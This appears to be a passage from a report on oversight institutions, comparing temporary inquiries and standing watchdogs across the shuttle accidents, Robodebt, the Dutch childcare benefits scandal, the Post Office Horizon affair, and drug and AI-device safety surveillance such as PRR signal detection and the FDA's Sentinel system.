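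The National Commission on Forensic Science was weak in a different way, because the Justice Department, which it advised, could close it. The department and NIST set it up in 2013, after a National Academy of Sciences report found that many forensic methods lacked a sound scientific basis. Its roughly 30 members included scientists, judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers. As a federal advisory committee, it had a two-year charter, which the department renewed once.

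Over four years the commission adopted more than 40 documents, and the department acted on some of them. In 2016, for instance, the attorney general told the department's laboratories and prosecutors to stop using the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty", which has no agreed scientific meaning. In April 2017 a new attorney general, Jeff Sessions, let the charter expire and moved the work to an adviser inside the department. Because the commission was due for renewal every two years, he could end it without publicly abolishing it. He also suspended a planned review of testimony that FBI experts had given in several forensic fields. The instructions already issued stayed in force, but the independent scientists could no longer check whether laboratories and courts were following them.

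### From Challenger to Columbia

Two space shuttle accidents show what can happen to a commission's findings over a longer period. NASA, the US space agency, lost *Challenger* in January 1986 and *Columbia* in February 2003, each with its crew of seven. A temporary body investigated each accident.

| | *Challenger* | *Columbia* |
|---|---|---|
| Physical cause | In cold weather, a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed and let hot gas escape | Foam from the fuel tank broke a hole in the wing, which let in hot gas on re-entry |
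| Earlier signs | Damaged seals on previous flights | Foam strikes on previous flights |
| Engineers' concerns | Advised against launching in the cold; managers overruled them | Asked for pictures of the wing in orbit; managers stopped the requests |
| Investigation | Presidential commission of 13, which reported in four months | Board of 13, which reported in just under seven months |
| Recommendations | 9 | 29 |

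The two accidents had unrelated physical causes but very similar organisational ones. In both cases, a fault that NASA's rules did not allow had appeared on flight after flight. Each safe return made it look more acceptable, until managers regarded it as a routine maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had studied the *Challenger* launch, called this process the normalisation of deviance. The *Columbia* board devoted a chapter of its report to the comparison and concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional failures behind the first accident. Sally Ride, a former astronaut who served on both investigations, said she heard echoes of *Challenger* in the *Columbia* accident.

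NASA redesigned the booster joint in response to the first commission, and no shuttle was lost to that fault again. The commission had asked for an independent National Research Council panel to oversee the redesign, so outside engineers checked the work before the shuttle returned to flight.

The commission had also told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office, so on paper it had adopted the recommendation. But the Columbia board found that the office lacked the authority the commission had intended, and safety staff were still funded by the programmes they were supposed to check. NASA supplied the progress report that the commission had requested after one year. Seventeen years and 87 successful missions separated the Challenger and Columbia accidents. During the 1990s the shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing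 power, and no one from the commission was there to examine how the cuts affected safety.

NASA already had a standing oversight body before both accidents, which weakens the case this history seems to make for one. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967. The panel had up to nine members, who reviewed NASA's operations and reported every year.

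The panel gave a serious warning less than ten months before the second accident, the breakup of *Columbia*. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as the panel's chair, told a House subcommittee that he had never been as worried about the shuttle's safety. He pointed to tight budgets, ageing equipment and postponed safety improvements, and said that nobody would know for certain when the margin of safety had worn too thin.

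The panel had so little effect partly because it could only advise and NASA's administrator appointed its members. NASA had replaced five of the nine after an earlier warning about the budget. Some of the five said the agency wanted to suppress their criticism, while NASA said it wanted younger members with newer skills. The panel also had to cover the whole agency, and the Challenger commission had already observed that a body with such broad duties could not be expected to find every problem. The panel's warnings were accurate but too general to give managers a reason to stop a particular flight, and they did not single out the foam. All nine members resigned in September 2003 after criticism from the Columbia board and Congress.

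A standing body can therefore outlast a commission and still fail at the same step. The panel watched NASA for 35 years, but it lacked both the detailed evidence to identify the fault and the authority to ground the shuttle.

### Commissions that kept checking

Some commissioners have continued their work after their commission officially ended. The members of the 9/11 Commission raised private money for the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, which campaigned for their recommendations and published report cards on them. The last report card, in December 2005, gave 17 of 41 items a D or an F. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Commission Should Investigate US Capitol Attack* credits the government with adopting 41 of the commission's major recommendations fully or in part. Both assessments can be right, since an agency can adopt a recommendation and carry it out badly.

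The Solarium commission's successor, CSC 2.0, has kept going for longer. Its *Mission and History* describes how the commission's former staff and commissioners set it up at FDD to assess progress every year. FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) found that the share of the original 82 recommendations fully implemented had fallen in a year from 48% (about 39) to 35% (about 29). FDD blames staff and budget cuts, missing leadership and the closure of a council through which companies had shared information with the government. A single review two years after the commission's report would have shown steady progress and missed the later reversal.

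But the assessment has weaknesses. The project's director is judging what became of his own commission's proposals. FDD also counts a recommendation as implemented once Congress has passed a law or officials have taken other definite action, which does not show that any network is safer. The project depends on donors, and because it has no legal power to demand documents, it needs officials who are willing to answer its questions.

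British chairs have tried to use their official position instead. Sir Brian Langstaff kept the Infected Blood Inquiry open after publishing its final report so that he could monitor the government's response. He could do this because his terms of reference covered the adequacy of the government's response. The Institute for Government points out that few chairs could do the same. Alexis Jay, who led the child sexual abuse inquiry to its end, wanted to set up a group with the Home Office to monitor her recommendations but could not, according to 5 Essex Chambers.

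NASA arranged a more demanding check after *Columbia*. The board had listed 15 recommendations that NASA had to complete before flying again, and NASA appointed an outside task group to judge whether it had done so. In 2005 the group concluded that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15. The shuttle *Discovery* launched that July, carrying new cameras and a redesigned fuel tank. The cameras showed a large piece of foam breaking away from another part of the tank. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA did not launch another shuttle for almost a year while engineers worked on the tank again.

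## Inquiries into automated public systems that had already done harm

The best evidence for temporary inquiries comes from three scandals over automated public systems: Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and the British Post Office's Horizon software. In each case the harm went on for years, although permanent watchdogs, tribunals or courts had chances to stop it. An inquiry with the power to compel evidence later established much that those bodies had not.

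None of the systems was advanced AI. Robodebt applied a fixed arithmetic rule, the Dutch tax office used a simple statistical model, and Horizon was accounting software. Anyone with the right records could recalculate a Robodebt debt by hand, but nobody can check a large language model's answer that way. The cases are therefore better evidence about how institutions respond to signs of harm than about how hard AI failures are to diagnose.

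### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia pays unemployment benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. In July 2015 the Department of Human Services began using tax records to look for people who had underreported their income. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to show that the difference was not undeclared pay. Anyone who could not do so received a demand for money.

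Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. She earns 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. The system therefore counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), the alleged overpayment is 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing.

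Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence.

The department knew about the problem before the launch. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which condenses a later royal commission's findings, an internal analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated figure. That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law. Human Services then removed the references to averaging from its proposal, and a cabinet committee approved the scheme in March 2015.

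Checks before Robodebt's launch had revealed both the inaccuracy and the legal problem. An outside body could therefore have found them in papers that the two departments already held, without years of data.

The scheme lasted in its original form until November 2019. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), a class action in the Federal Court of Australia, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that relied on averaged tax data. It had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

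### What the permanent bodies did

The Commonwealth Ombudsman is a standing office that investigates complaints about Australian government agencies. It received 331 complaints about Centrelink's automated debts between November 2016 and March 2017, and opened an investigation in January 2017. *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) summarises the findings, which included poor planning, inadequate testing and bad communication with the public.

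The report did not say that averaging was unlawful, and it described the system as "capable of accurately calculating the debt" (quoted in Computerworld's *Ombudsman*, 2017). Human Services accepted all eight recommendations, and both departments kept citing the report to defend the scheme.

In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) published a second report, which found "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. The office had checked whether its advice had been followed, which many inquiries never do. But the recommendations did not deal with averaging itself, so the department could carry them out and still send people false debts.

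A draft of the second report contained a section on whether the scheme was legal. The head of Human Services told the Ombudsman that there was no uncertainty about the law and that the section might prejudice a court case. The Ombudsman removed the section on 13 March 2019. Two weeks later, before the report came out, government lawyers advised her department that the woman who had brought the case had good prospects of winning, but nobody told the Ombudsman.

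Another permanent body, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, had already found the fault. It heard individual challenges to government decisions, and on 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging alone provided too little evidence for a debt. The department did not appeal, but it kept using averaging for everyone else. The Ombudsman's first report came out a month after the ruling, but the tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at this level, and the royal commission thought he had probably never heard of it.

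The Information Commissioner, who enforces Australian privacy law, also examined parts of the scheme. The office had received A$4.7 million over four years to oversee a related programme for matching government data. It could have opened a full investigation but chose limited assessments, which gave it no power to demand records. The royal commission considered this approach "too muted".

### What the royal commission added

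Lawsuits ended Robodebt. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in February 2019, and Deanna Amato challenged hers in June. The royal commission found that the government tried in both cases to avoid a ruling on averaging. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that the method was unlawful, but the responsible minister learned of this advice only five weeks later. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, and the court declared Amato's debt invalid later that month. The whole scheme closed in June 2020.

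These cases left open how much officials had known. When the Federal Court approved the class action settlement in June 2021, the judge said that ministers and senior officials should have realised that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme came to a harsher conclusion. Royal commissions are Australia's most powerful form of temporary inquiry, and a new government set this one up in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It issued 380 notices demanding information or documents, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It reported on 7 July 2023, less than 11 months after it began.

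The commission's central finding was that officials had deceived the Ombudsman. In January 2017, staff from Social Services met his investigators and failed to mention the 2014 legal advice. The department then sought another opinion from one of the lawyers who had written that advice. She advised that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The commission found that this opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it. The department at first gave the Ombudsman only the newer opinion. On 1 March it sent both, falsely claiming that Human Services had changed the scheme in response to the earlier concerns.

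Human Services also tried to influence the wording of the first report. InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022) quotes an official who called the request for comments "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". Another official admitted to the commission that one edit was meant to make a sentence less scathing.

The commission also blamed the Ombudsman's office, which had not examined the scheme's legality in its 2017 report or obtained its own legal advice, and had dealt inadequately with whether the debts were accurate. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports the commission's finding that the report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". This weak review was worse than no review because it gave the departments a response to critics that looked independent.

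Its power to compel evidence allowed the commission to establish deliberate concealment, which neither the Ombudsman nor the court had done. It could not punish anyone, so that work fell to a standing body, the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026, that body found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled Social Services while officials were preparing the proposal in 2015, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corruption. It sent nobody to prosecutors, partly because key admissions made during its investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

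The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. One asked the government to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical workings and fairness. The commission had seen many existing watchdogs fail, but it still thought this work needed a standing body.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

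The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare and reclaims it if they turn out not to qualify. For years it applied the rules so strictly that a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the bill, or could not prove they had paid it, might have to return a whole year's allowance. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

In 2013 the tax office introduced a model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a risk score. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores but could not see what had raised the scores. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

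The model caused only part of the harm. It selected people for scrutiny, while the repayment rule made small mistakes ruinous. The tax office also ran fraud investigations that treated every customer of a childcare agency as a suspect. In 2014 it stopped the allowances of hundreds of families who used one agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong.

Here a permanent watchdog identified a serious injustice fairly early. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the tax office had treated 232 of these families far too harshly. The Ombudsman recommended compensation but could not order it, and the families waited years for the money. Journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions and gradually showed that the problem went far beyond one agency.

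In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had handled data on nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it no longer needed, and had used nationality both in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud. The authority fined the office €2.75 million the following year. It had established how one part of the system discriminated, but only seven years after the model came into use.

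A temporary parliamentary committee then investigated the whole affair. It questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020 and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December. One witness, a tax office lawyer, had warned in writing in March 2017 that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. The committee concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers and the tax office, but also parliament for passing a harsh law and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh repayments. The government resigned in January 2021.

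The committee's broad mandate let it reach conclusions that a privacy regulator could not have reached, because most of the harm had nothing to do with data protection. It could also build on the work of the Ombudsman, the data protection authority, journalists and an earlier advisory committee, who had already uncovered many of the facts.

### What the new Dutch unit has found

After the scandal, the Netherlands gave the Dutch Data Protection Authority a new permanent task. The authority's Department for the Coordination of Algorithmic Oversight regularly reports on the use of algorithms and AI throughout the country, from simple automated rules to complex machine learning. One of these reports is the *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024).

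Its fifth report, in July 2025, focused on emotion recognition, software meant to infer people's feelings from signs such as their face or voice. Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands* notes that the report highlighted growing use of this software. The sixth, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), covered recruitment. It found that both employers and applicants were using much more AI, for tasks ranging from writing job advertisements to holding video interviews with virtual recruiters. More applicants are therefore exposed to the slow harm that biased screening can cause.

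The sixth report also found that the risks of AI had increased and that organisations often labelled their AI systems as mere algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). An organisation that does not recognise its system as AI may not apply the AI rules to it. The authority complained that the government was making too little progress on technical standards and supervision arrangements.

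In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned of possible risks from debt collectors' growing use of algorithms and AI (Nieuws.nl, *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus*, 2026). The industry deserves attention after Robodebt because it also makes automated claims against people with little money.

The unit can follow these changes every year, which the parliamentary committee could not. But knowing that more employers use AI doesn't show which systems reject people unfairly. To find that out, somebody has to obtain a particular system's records and examine its decisions, as the authority did with the tax office. Such investigations take staff and money, and *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reported that the authority's budget would fall by €3.1 million in 2027, to €56.8 million.

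### Horizon and the Post Office

The British government-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Independent business people called subpostmasters run most of these branches. Horizon recorded their sales and calculated how much cash and stock they should have. If they had less, the Post Office usually held them liable for the difference.

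Some of these shortfalls did not exist. One early fault could prevent the terminals in a branch from sharing transactions correctly. Another came to light in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, when a screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The subpostmaster kept pressing the enter key, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000. It then showed a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu's staff could also alter a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

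The Post Office brought most of the resulting prosecutions itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the alleged theft. From 2000, courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters rarely had such evidence, because Fujitsu held the error records. Courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

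Subpostmasters had reported unexplained shortfalls from the beginning. The magazine Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009. In 2012, under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight, who reported in 2013 that they had found software defects. The Post Office ended their work in 2015. No standing body was responsible for testing whether Horizon's figures were reliable enough to support convictions. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, a permanent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, received the first Horizon applications in 2015 but did not send any cases back to the courts until 2020.

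In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters against the Post Office, the High Court ruled that defects in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. The court established these faults from Fujitsu's internal records and the evidence of technical experts, before any public inquiry began. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021.

The government set up an inquiry in September 2020, more than 20 years after the first branches received Horizon. Ministers gave it compulsory powers only in June 2021. Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report* counts 226 days of hearings, 298 witnesses who gave oral evidence and more than 270,000 documents. The first volume of the final report, published in July 2025, covered compensation and the effects on people's lives. According to The Independent, the inquiry found that at least 59 people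 had contemplated suicide and there was a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened. The inquiry also found that senior people at the Post Office should have known that the system was faulty.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists other subjects the inquiry has examined, including what Post Office and Fujitsu executives knew and when, and how the government oversaw the Post Office, which it owned. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said the remaining findings would come no earlier than September 2026 and described even that date as unlikely. The police were waiting for those findings before recommending criminal charges, so the inquiry's thoroughness also delayed the criminal process.

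The Cabinet Office tracks the government's response to the inquiry's recommendations on a public page, *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026), last updated in October 2026.

### Did the watchdogs lack powers?

The permanent bodies may have failed mainly because they lacked legal powers, rather than because they were permanent. If so, a standing body with the powers of a royal commission might have found the same things sooner.

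Robodebt only partly supports this explanation. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* points out that the Ombudsman could issue formal notices requiring people to hand over documents and answer questions, with penalties for refusing. He issued none, and his office instead sent requests and assumed that officials would respond honestly. The office did lack one useful power that Australia's auditor-general had, the power to search the departments' computer systems directly. A 2024 bill proposed adding this power and a legal duty for officials to assist the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the government had carried out the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

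More documents might not have been enough. The Ombudsman's office had both legal opinions nearly six weeks before it published its first report, but accepted the department's explanation of why they differed. The instructions to the lawyers who wrote the 2014 advice would have shown that this explanation was false. Officials withheld those instructions, but the office could have demanded them with a formal notice. It could also have paid for its own legal opinion.

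Testing the arithmetic would also have taken little work. If 95% of averaged debts were wrong, as the 2014 analysis suggested, the chance that three picked at random would all be right was 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. An investigator with the payslips for a handful of cases would almost certainly have seen the error, although so few cases could not have shown how much money was involved.

The Ombudsman's permanence may partly explain why it did not press harder. It deals with the same departments every year, so it has a reason to keep them cooperative, whereas a royal commission is temporary. The commission accepted that cooperation was important but thought the Ombudsman had to be willing to take a stand.

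The royal commission also worked in easier conditions. It examined the scheme after it had ended, the government had admitted that the debts were unlawful, and voters had removed the ministers who defended it. The Ombudsman investigated while the scheme was still running and those ministers wanted to keep it. A royal commission in 2017 would have needed approval from the same government. An ombudsman who uses his power to open investigations on his own initiative has an advantage here.

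A lack of powers better explains what happened in the Netherlands. The National Ombudsman found that the Eindhoven families had been treated unjustly but could not make the tax office pay them. The data protection authority had stronger powers and used them, though late and only within privacy law. The gap was larger with Horizon, because no permanent body was responsible for checking the software. These cases suggest that a standing body needs a mandate that covers the harm, powers to compel evidence and the will to use them, but they do not suggest that making it temporary would help.

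### How long the truth took to emerge

In two of the three cases, detection lag was short or zero because the organisations running the systems, which could have acted, received clear warnings at or before the start. The public finding came many years later. Somebody inside therefore already knew much of what the inquiries uncovered.

The start date of the harm in the Dutch case is approximate. The table counts from the introduction of the risk model, but the tax office had already applied harsh repayment rules before then.

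| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of harm | July 2015 | 2013 | 1999–2000 |
| First warning | Legal advice and accuracy check, 2014 | Objections from Eindhoven families, 2014 | Subpostmasters' reports of shortfalls, 1999–2000 |
| First official review | Ombudsman, January to April 2017 | National Ombudsman, August 2017 | Second Sight, hired by the Post Office, 2012–13 |
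| Full finding | Royal commission, July 2023 | Parliamentary committee, December 2020 | High Court on the software, December 2019; inquiry on its human impact, July 2025 |
| Detection lag | None: officials knew before the launch | At most about 4 years, to the internal legal warning of March 2017 | About a year or less: the Post Office and Fujitsu knew of accounting faults during the rollout |
| Time from start of harm to full finding | 8 years | More than 7 years | About 20 years for the software faults |

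## How surveillance of medicines and medical devices finds harm

While Robodebt, the Dutch benefits system and Horizon were doing harm, no outside body routinely gathered evidence from everyone affected. Drug regulators have tried to do this since the 1960s. After thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first national reporting schemes, according to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*. Many other countries followed. These schemes detect rare, striking reactions much better than small increases in common illnesses. The American rules for medical devices that use AI have a similar weakness.

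### From a suspicion to a new warning

The process usually begins when a doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects that a medicine has caused harm and tells the regulator or the manufacturer. This is called spontaneous reporting, and it does not require proof that the medicine was responsible. In the United States, reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients, but manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive.

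*Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* notes that adverse drug reaction reports can reveal rare and unexpected reactions that trials may miss. By the rule of three, even a trial of 3,000 patients could miss a reaction that affects nearly 1 in 1,000.

Next, staff code each report using a standard dictionary of medical terms called MedDRA. One doctor may write "heart attack", another "coronary" and a third "MI", and a computer counts these reports together only if they have the same code. Inconsistent coding can hide a problem by scattering it across several categories. Staff also have to remove duplicates, because a hospital and a manufacturer may both report the same case.

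The regulator then searches the coded reports for signals. One common method compares reports on one drug with reports on all other drugs, as in this invented example.

| | Reports naming the event | Reports not naming it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug in question | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the event's share of the reports on this drug, divided by its share of the reports on all the others:

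PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/1,000) / (500/100,000) = 2% / 0.5% = 4

If this drug's reports followed the same pattern as the rest, about 5 of the 1,000 would name the event. The probability of getting 20 or more by chance alone is less than one in a million. Under a rule of thumb that Stephen Evans and colleagues published in 2001, a signal deserves attention if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2 and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. This example easily meets all three.

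A high proportional reporting ratio (PRR) doesn't show that the drug caused the event, so reviewers read the individual reports to see whether the harm began after treatment started, whether it ended when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether another illness could explain it. They also look for the same pattern in clinical trials and health records.

A single case is sometimes enough to start an assessment. *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) describes a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a type of heart medicine called a beta-blocker. The FDA used health records to find out why children were taking beta-blockers and how often they had low blood sugar. It then approved new warnings for these medicines, covering children and anyone unable to describe their symptoms.

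A regulator that finds a real danger can change the label, restrict who may use the drug or take it off the market. It may later need to check whether a restriction still makes sense. From 2015 a joint safety programme required regular blood tests for American patients taking clozapine, a treatment for schizophrenia, because the drug can dangerously reduce the number of white blood cells. The FDA began to re-examine the programme in 2023, using health records to see whether patients were having the tests and what happened to those whose counts fell. It ended the programme in June 2025.

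### Why the ratio is not a rate of harm

The PRR compares reports with other reports and doesn't account for how many people took the drug. In the example, the PRR would be 4 whether 100,000 or 10 million people took the drug, although the 20 reports would amount to one for every 5,000 users in the first case and one for every 500,000 in the second.

Factors unrelated to the patient's risk can also change the ratio. Suppose a television programme about rashes prompts 3,000 extra reports of rashes on the same drug. The 20 reports of the original event are now 20 out of 4,000, or 0.5%, and the PRR falls to 1. The signal has disappeared, although the drug is as dangerous as before. If the programme had been about the original event, the extra reports could have pushed the ratio up. A drug that made every side effect twice as common would also have a PRR of 1 for each, as long as people were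 equally likely to report each one.

Most suspected reactions never reach a regulator. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review by Lorna Hazell and a colleague that found under-reporting rates as high as 94%. At that rate, 20 reports would represent more than 300 cases. If the under-reporting rate were the same for every drug and every event, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) would stay about the same, though the smaller number of reports would make it less reliable.

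The share of harmful drug reactions that gets reported varies widely. A Canadian study counted 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away, and found that the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. At one Australian centre, staff had reported nearly 72% of severe skin reactions to drugs. A regulator therefore can't multiply its reports by a fixed number to estimate how many people a drug has harmed.

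These weaknesses matter least when an event is rare and doctors strongly suspect drugs of causing it. For example, a handful of reports of an unusual liver disease may be enough to detect a harm. The problem is most serious when a drug makes a common illness somewhat more common, because each case looks like one that would have happened without the drug.

### Vioxx

Heart attacks are common among older people, so a doctor whose patient has one may not suspect a painkiller. The FDA approved Vioxx, Merck's brand of the painkiller rofecoxib, in May 1999. Merck had developed it to treat pain and arthritis with less damage to the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen.

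In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis confirmed that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. But 0.4% of the patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Because the trial had no placebo group, it could not show whether Vioxx was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. Merck favoured the second explanation. In April 2002, after long negotiations with the FDA, Merck added information about the heart findings to the label and kept Vioxx on sale.

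A second trial, this time against a placebo, largely settled the question. Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps in about 2,600 people who had already had them. Patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 for those on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval and nearly four years after a medical journal published the first trial.

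In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, and his colleagues calculated that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary heart disease in the United States. The figure is rough because they had to combine the risks seen in trials with estimates of how common heart disease would have been among users without the drug.

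The second trial's figures help explain why spontaneous reports could not have settled the matter. The drug added about 0.7 clotting events per 100 patients a year. A doctor with 20 patients taking it would have seen about one extra event every seven years, and about one that would have happened anyway. A database that followed 10,000 such patients for a year would have recorded about 150 events instead of 78. Chance would usually move the lower figure by only about 9 either way, so the difference would have been obvious.

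The first strong signal of harm from Vioxx came about a year after approval. Most of the delay came afterwards, while the company and the FDA disagreed about what the signal meant. At the time, the FDA had no general power to order a company to run a new safety study or change the label of a drug already on sale. It could negotiate or take the drastic step of trying to withdraw the drug's approval.

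### From a temporary committee to a permanent system

After Vioxx, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a private non-profit that advised the government on health, to examine the country's drug safety system. The institute appointed a temporary committee, which published *The Future of Drug Safety* in September 2006. The committee wanted the FDA to have clearer powers to require studies and label changes after approval. It also called for more money for safety work and better use of large databases of health records.

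Congress passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act a year later. The law allowed the FDA to require safety studies and label changes for drugs already on sale. Section 905 required the agency to build an active surveillance system, in which it searches health records for harm without waiting for reports. Congress left out some of the committee's proposals, including a fixed six-year term for the head of the FDA.

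The committee gave legislators a detailed set of proposals when they needed one. The FDA's authority to collect fees from drug companies was about to expire, so Congress had to pass a drug bill in 2007 anyway. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission later benefited similarly from the annual defence bill. Senate hearings, lawsuits and press coverage had also created pressure for drug reform, so the committee was not solely responsible for the 2007 law.

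Building the system, which the FDA called Sentinel, took much longer than writing the report. According to the FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access to the Sentinel System's data network*, the agency announced full-scale operation in 2016, when Sentinel covered at least 100 million people. That was ten years after the committee had reported. Only a permanent agency could have spent a decade carrying out the change that the temporary committee proposed.

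### How Sentinel counts harm

Sentinel draws mainly on insurance claims, which record the medicines patients collect and the diagnoses and treatments they receive. The organisations that hold the data convert it to a common format, so the FDA can run the same analysis on each organisation's data without putting everyone's records in one place.

A typical study compares people who have just begun taking a drug with a similar group taking another treatment. Analysts count the harmful events in each group and divide by the total time its members spent on treatment. One person followed for a year contributes one person-year. If there are 150 heart attacks in 10,000 person-years on one drug and 75 in the same amount of time on another, the rates are 1.5 and 0.75 per 100 person-years. Because the time on treatment is known, these rates estimate how often the harm occurs, which a PRR cannot do.

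The groups may still differ in ways that bias the comparison. If doctors give the new drug to sicker patients, it can look dangerous even when it is harmless. Analysts adjust for differences they can see, such as age and earlier illnesses, but claims data contain few clinical details. The FDA has been linking some claims to electronic health records to add clinical detail.

According to the Sentinel Initiative, by October 2025 its system held 1.5 billion person-years of data and was still adding to the records of 138.7 million people. The FDA has a strong reason to use the system, because before ordering a company to carry out a safety study, the agency must decide that neither spontaneous reports nor Sentinel's analysis system can answer the question.

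Sentinel has so far been more useful for testing suspicions than for discovering new dangers. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA used it to evaluate 11 safety signals that emerged after approval and to conduct planned monitoring of 12 drugs. One of the planned studies examined serious infections among people taking ustekinumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and led to no further action.

The FDA has also begun using the system to search for harms nobody has suspected yet. Most of these analyses found only side effects already known from trials. Two produced statistical alerts, and the FDA closed both without a full evaluation. These results could mean the drugs were safe or the method missed something, and two alerts are far too few to tell which. The Sentinel Operations Center published these results and also runs the system under contract to the FDA, so the assessment is not independent.

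Spontaneous reporting and active surveillance depend on each other. The nadolol assessment started with one infant, and health records then helped show how large the problem was. Analysts can use a database to count heart attacks that no doctor would have blamed on a drug, but it is much harder to search for a reaction that has no diagnosis code or that nobody has described.

### What reports about AI-enabled devices contain

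The FDA regulates some medical AI as devices, including software that looks for tumours in scans or predicts which patients will deteriorate. By August 2024 it had authorised 950 such products. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) puts the number at more than 1,600. Most reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not have to test it on new patients first.

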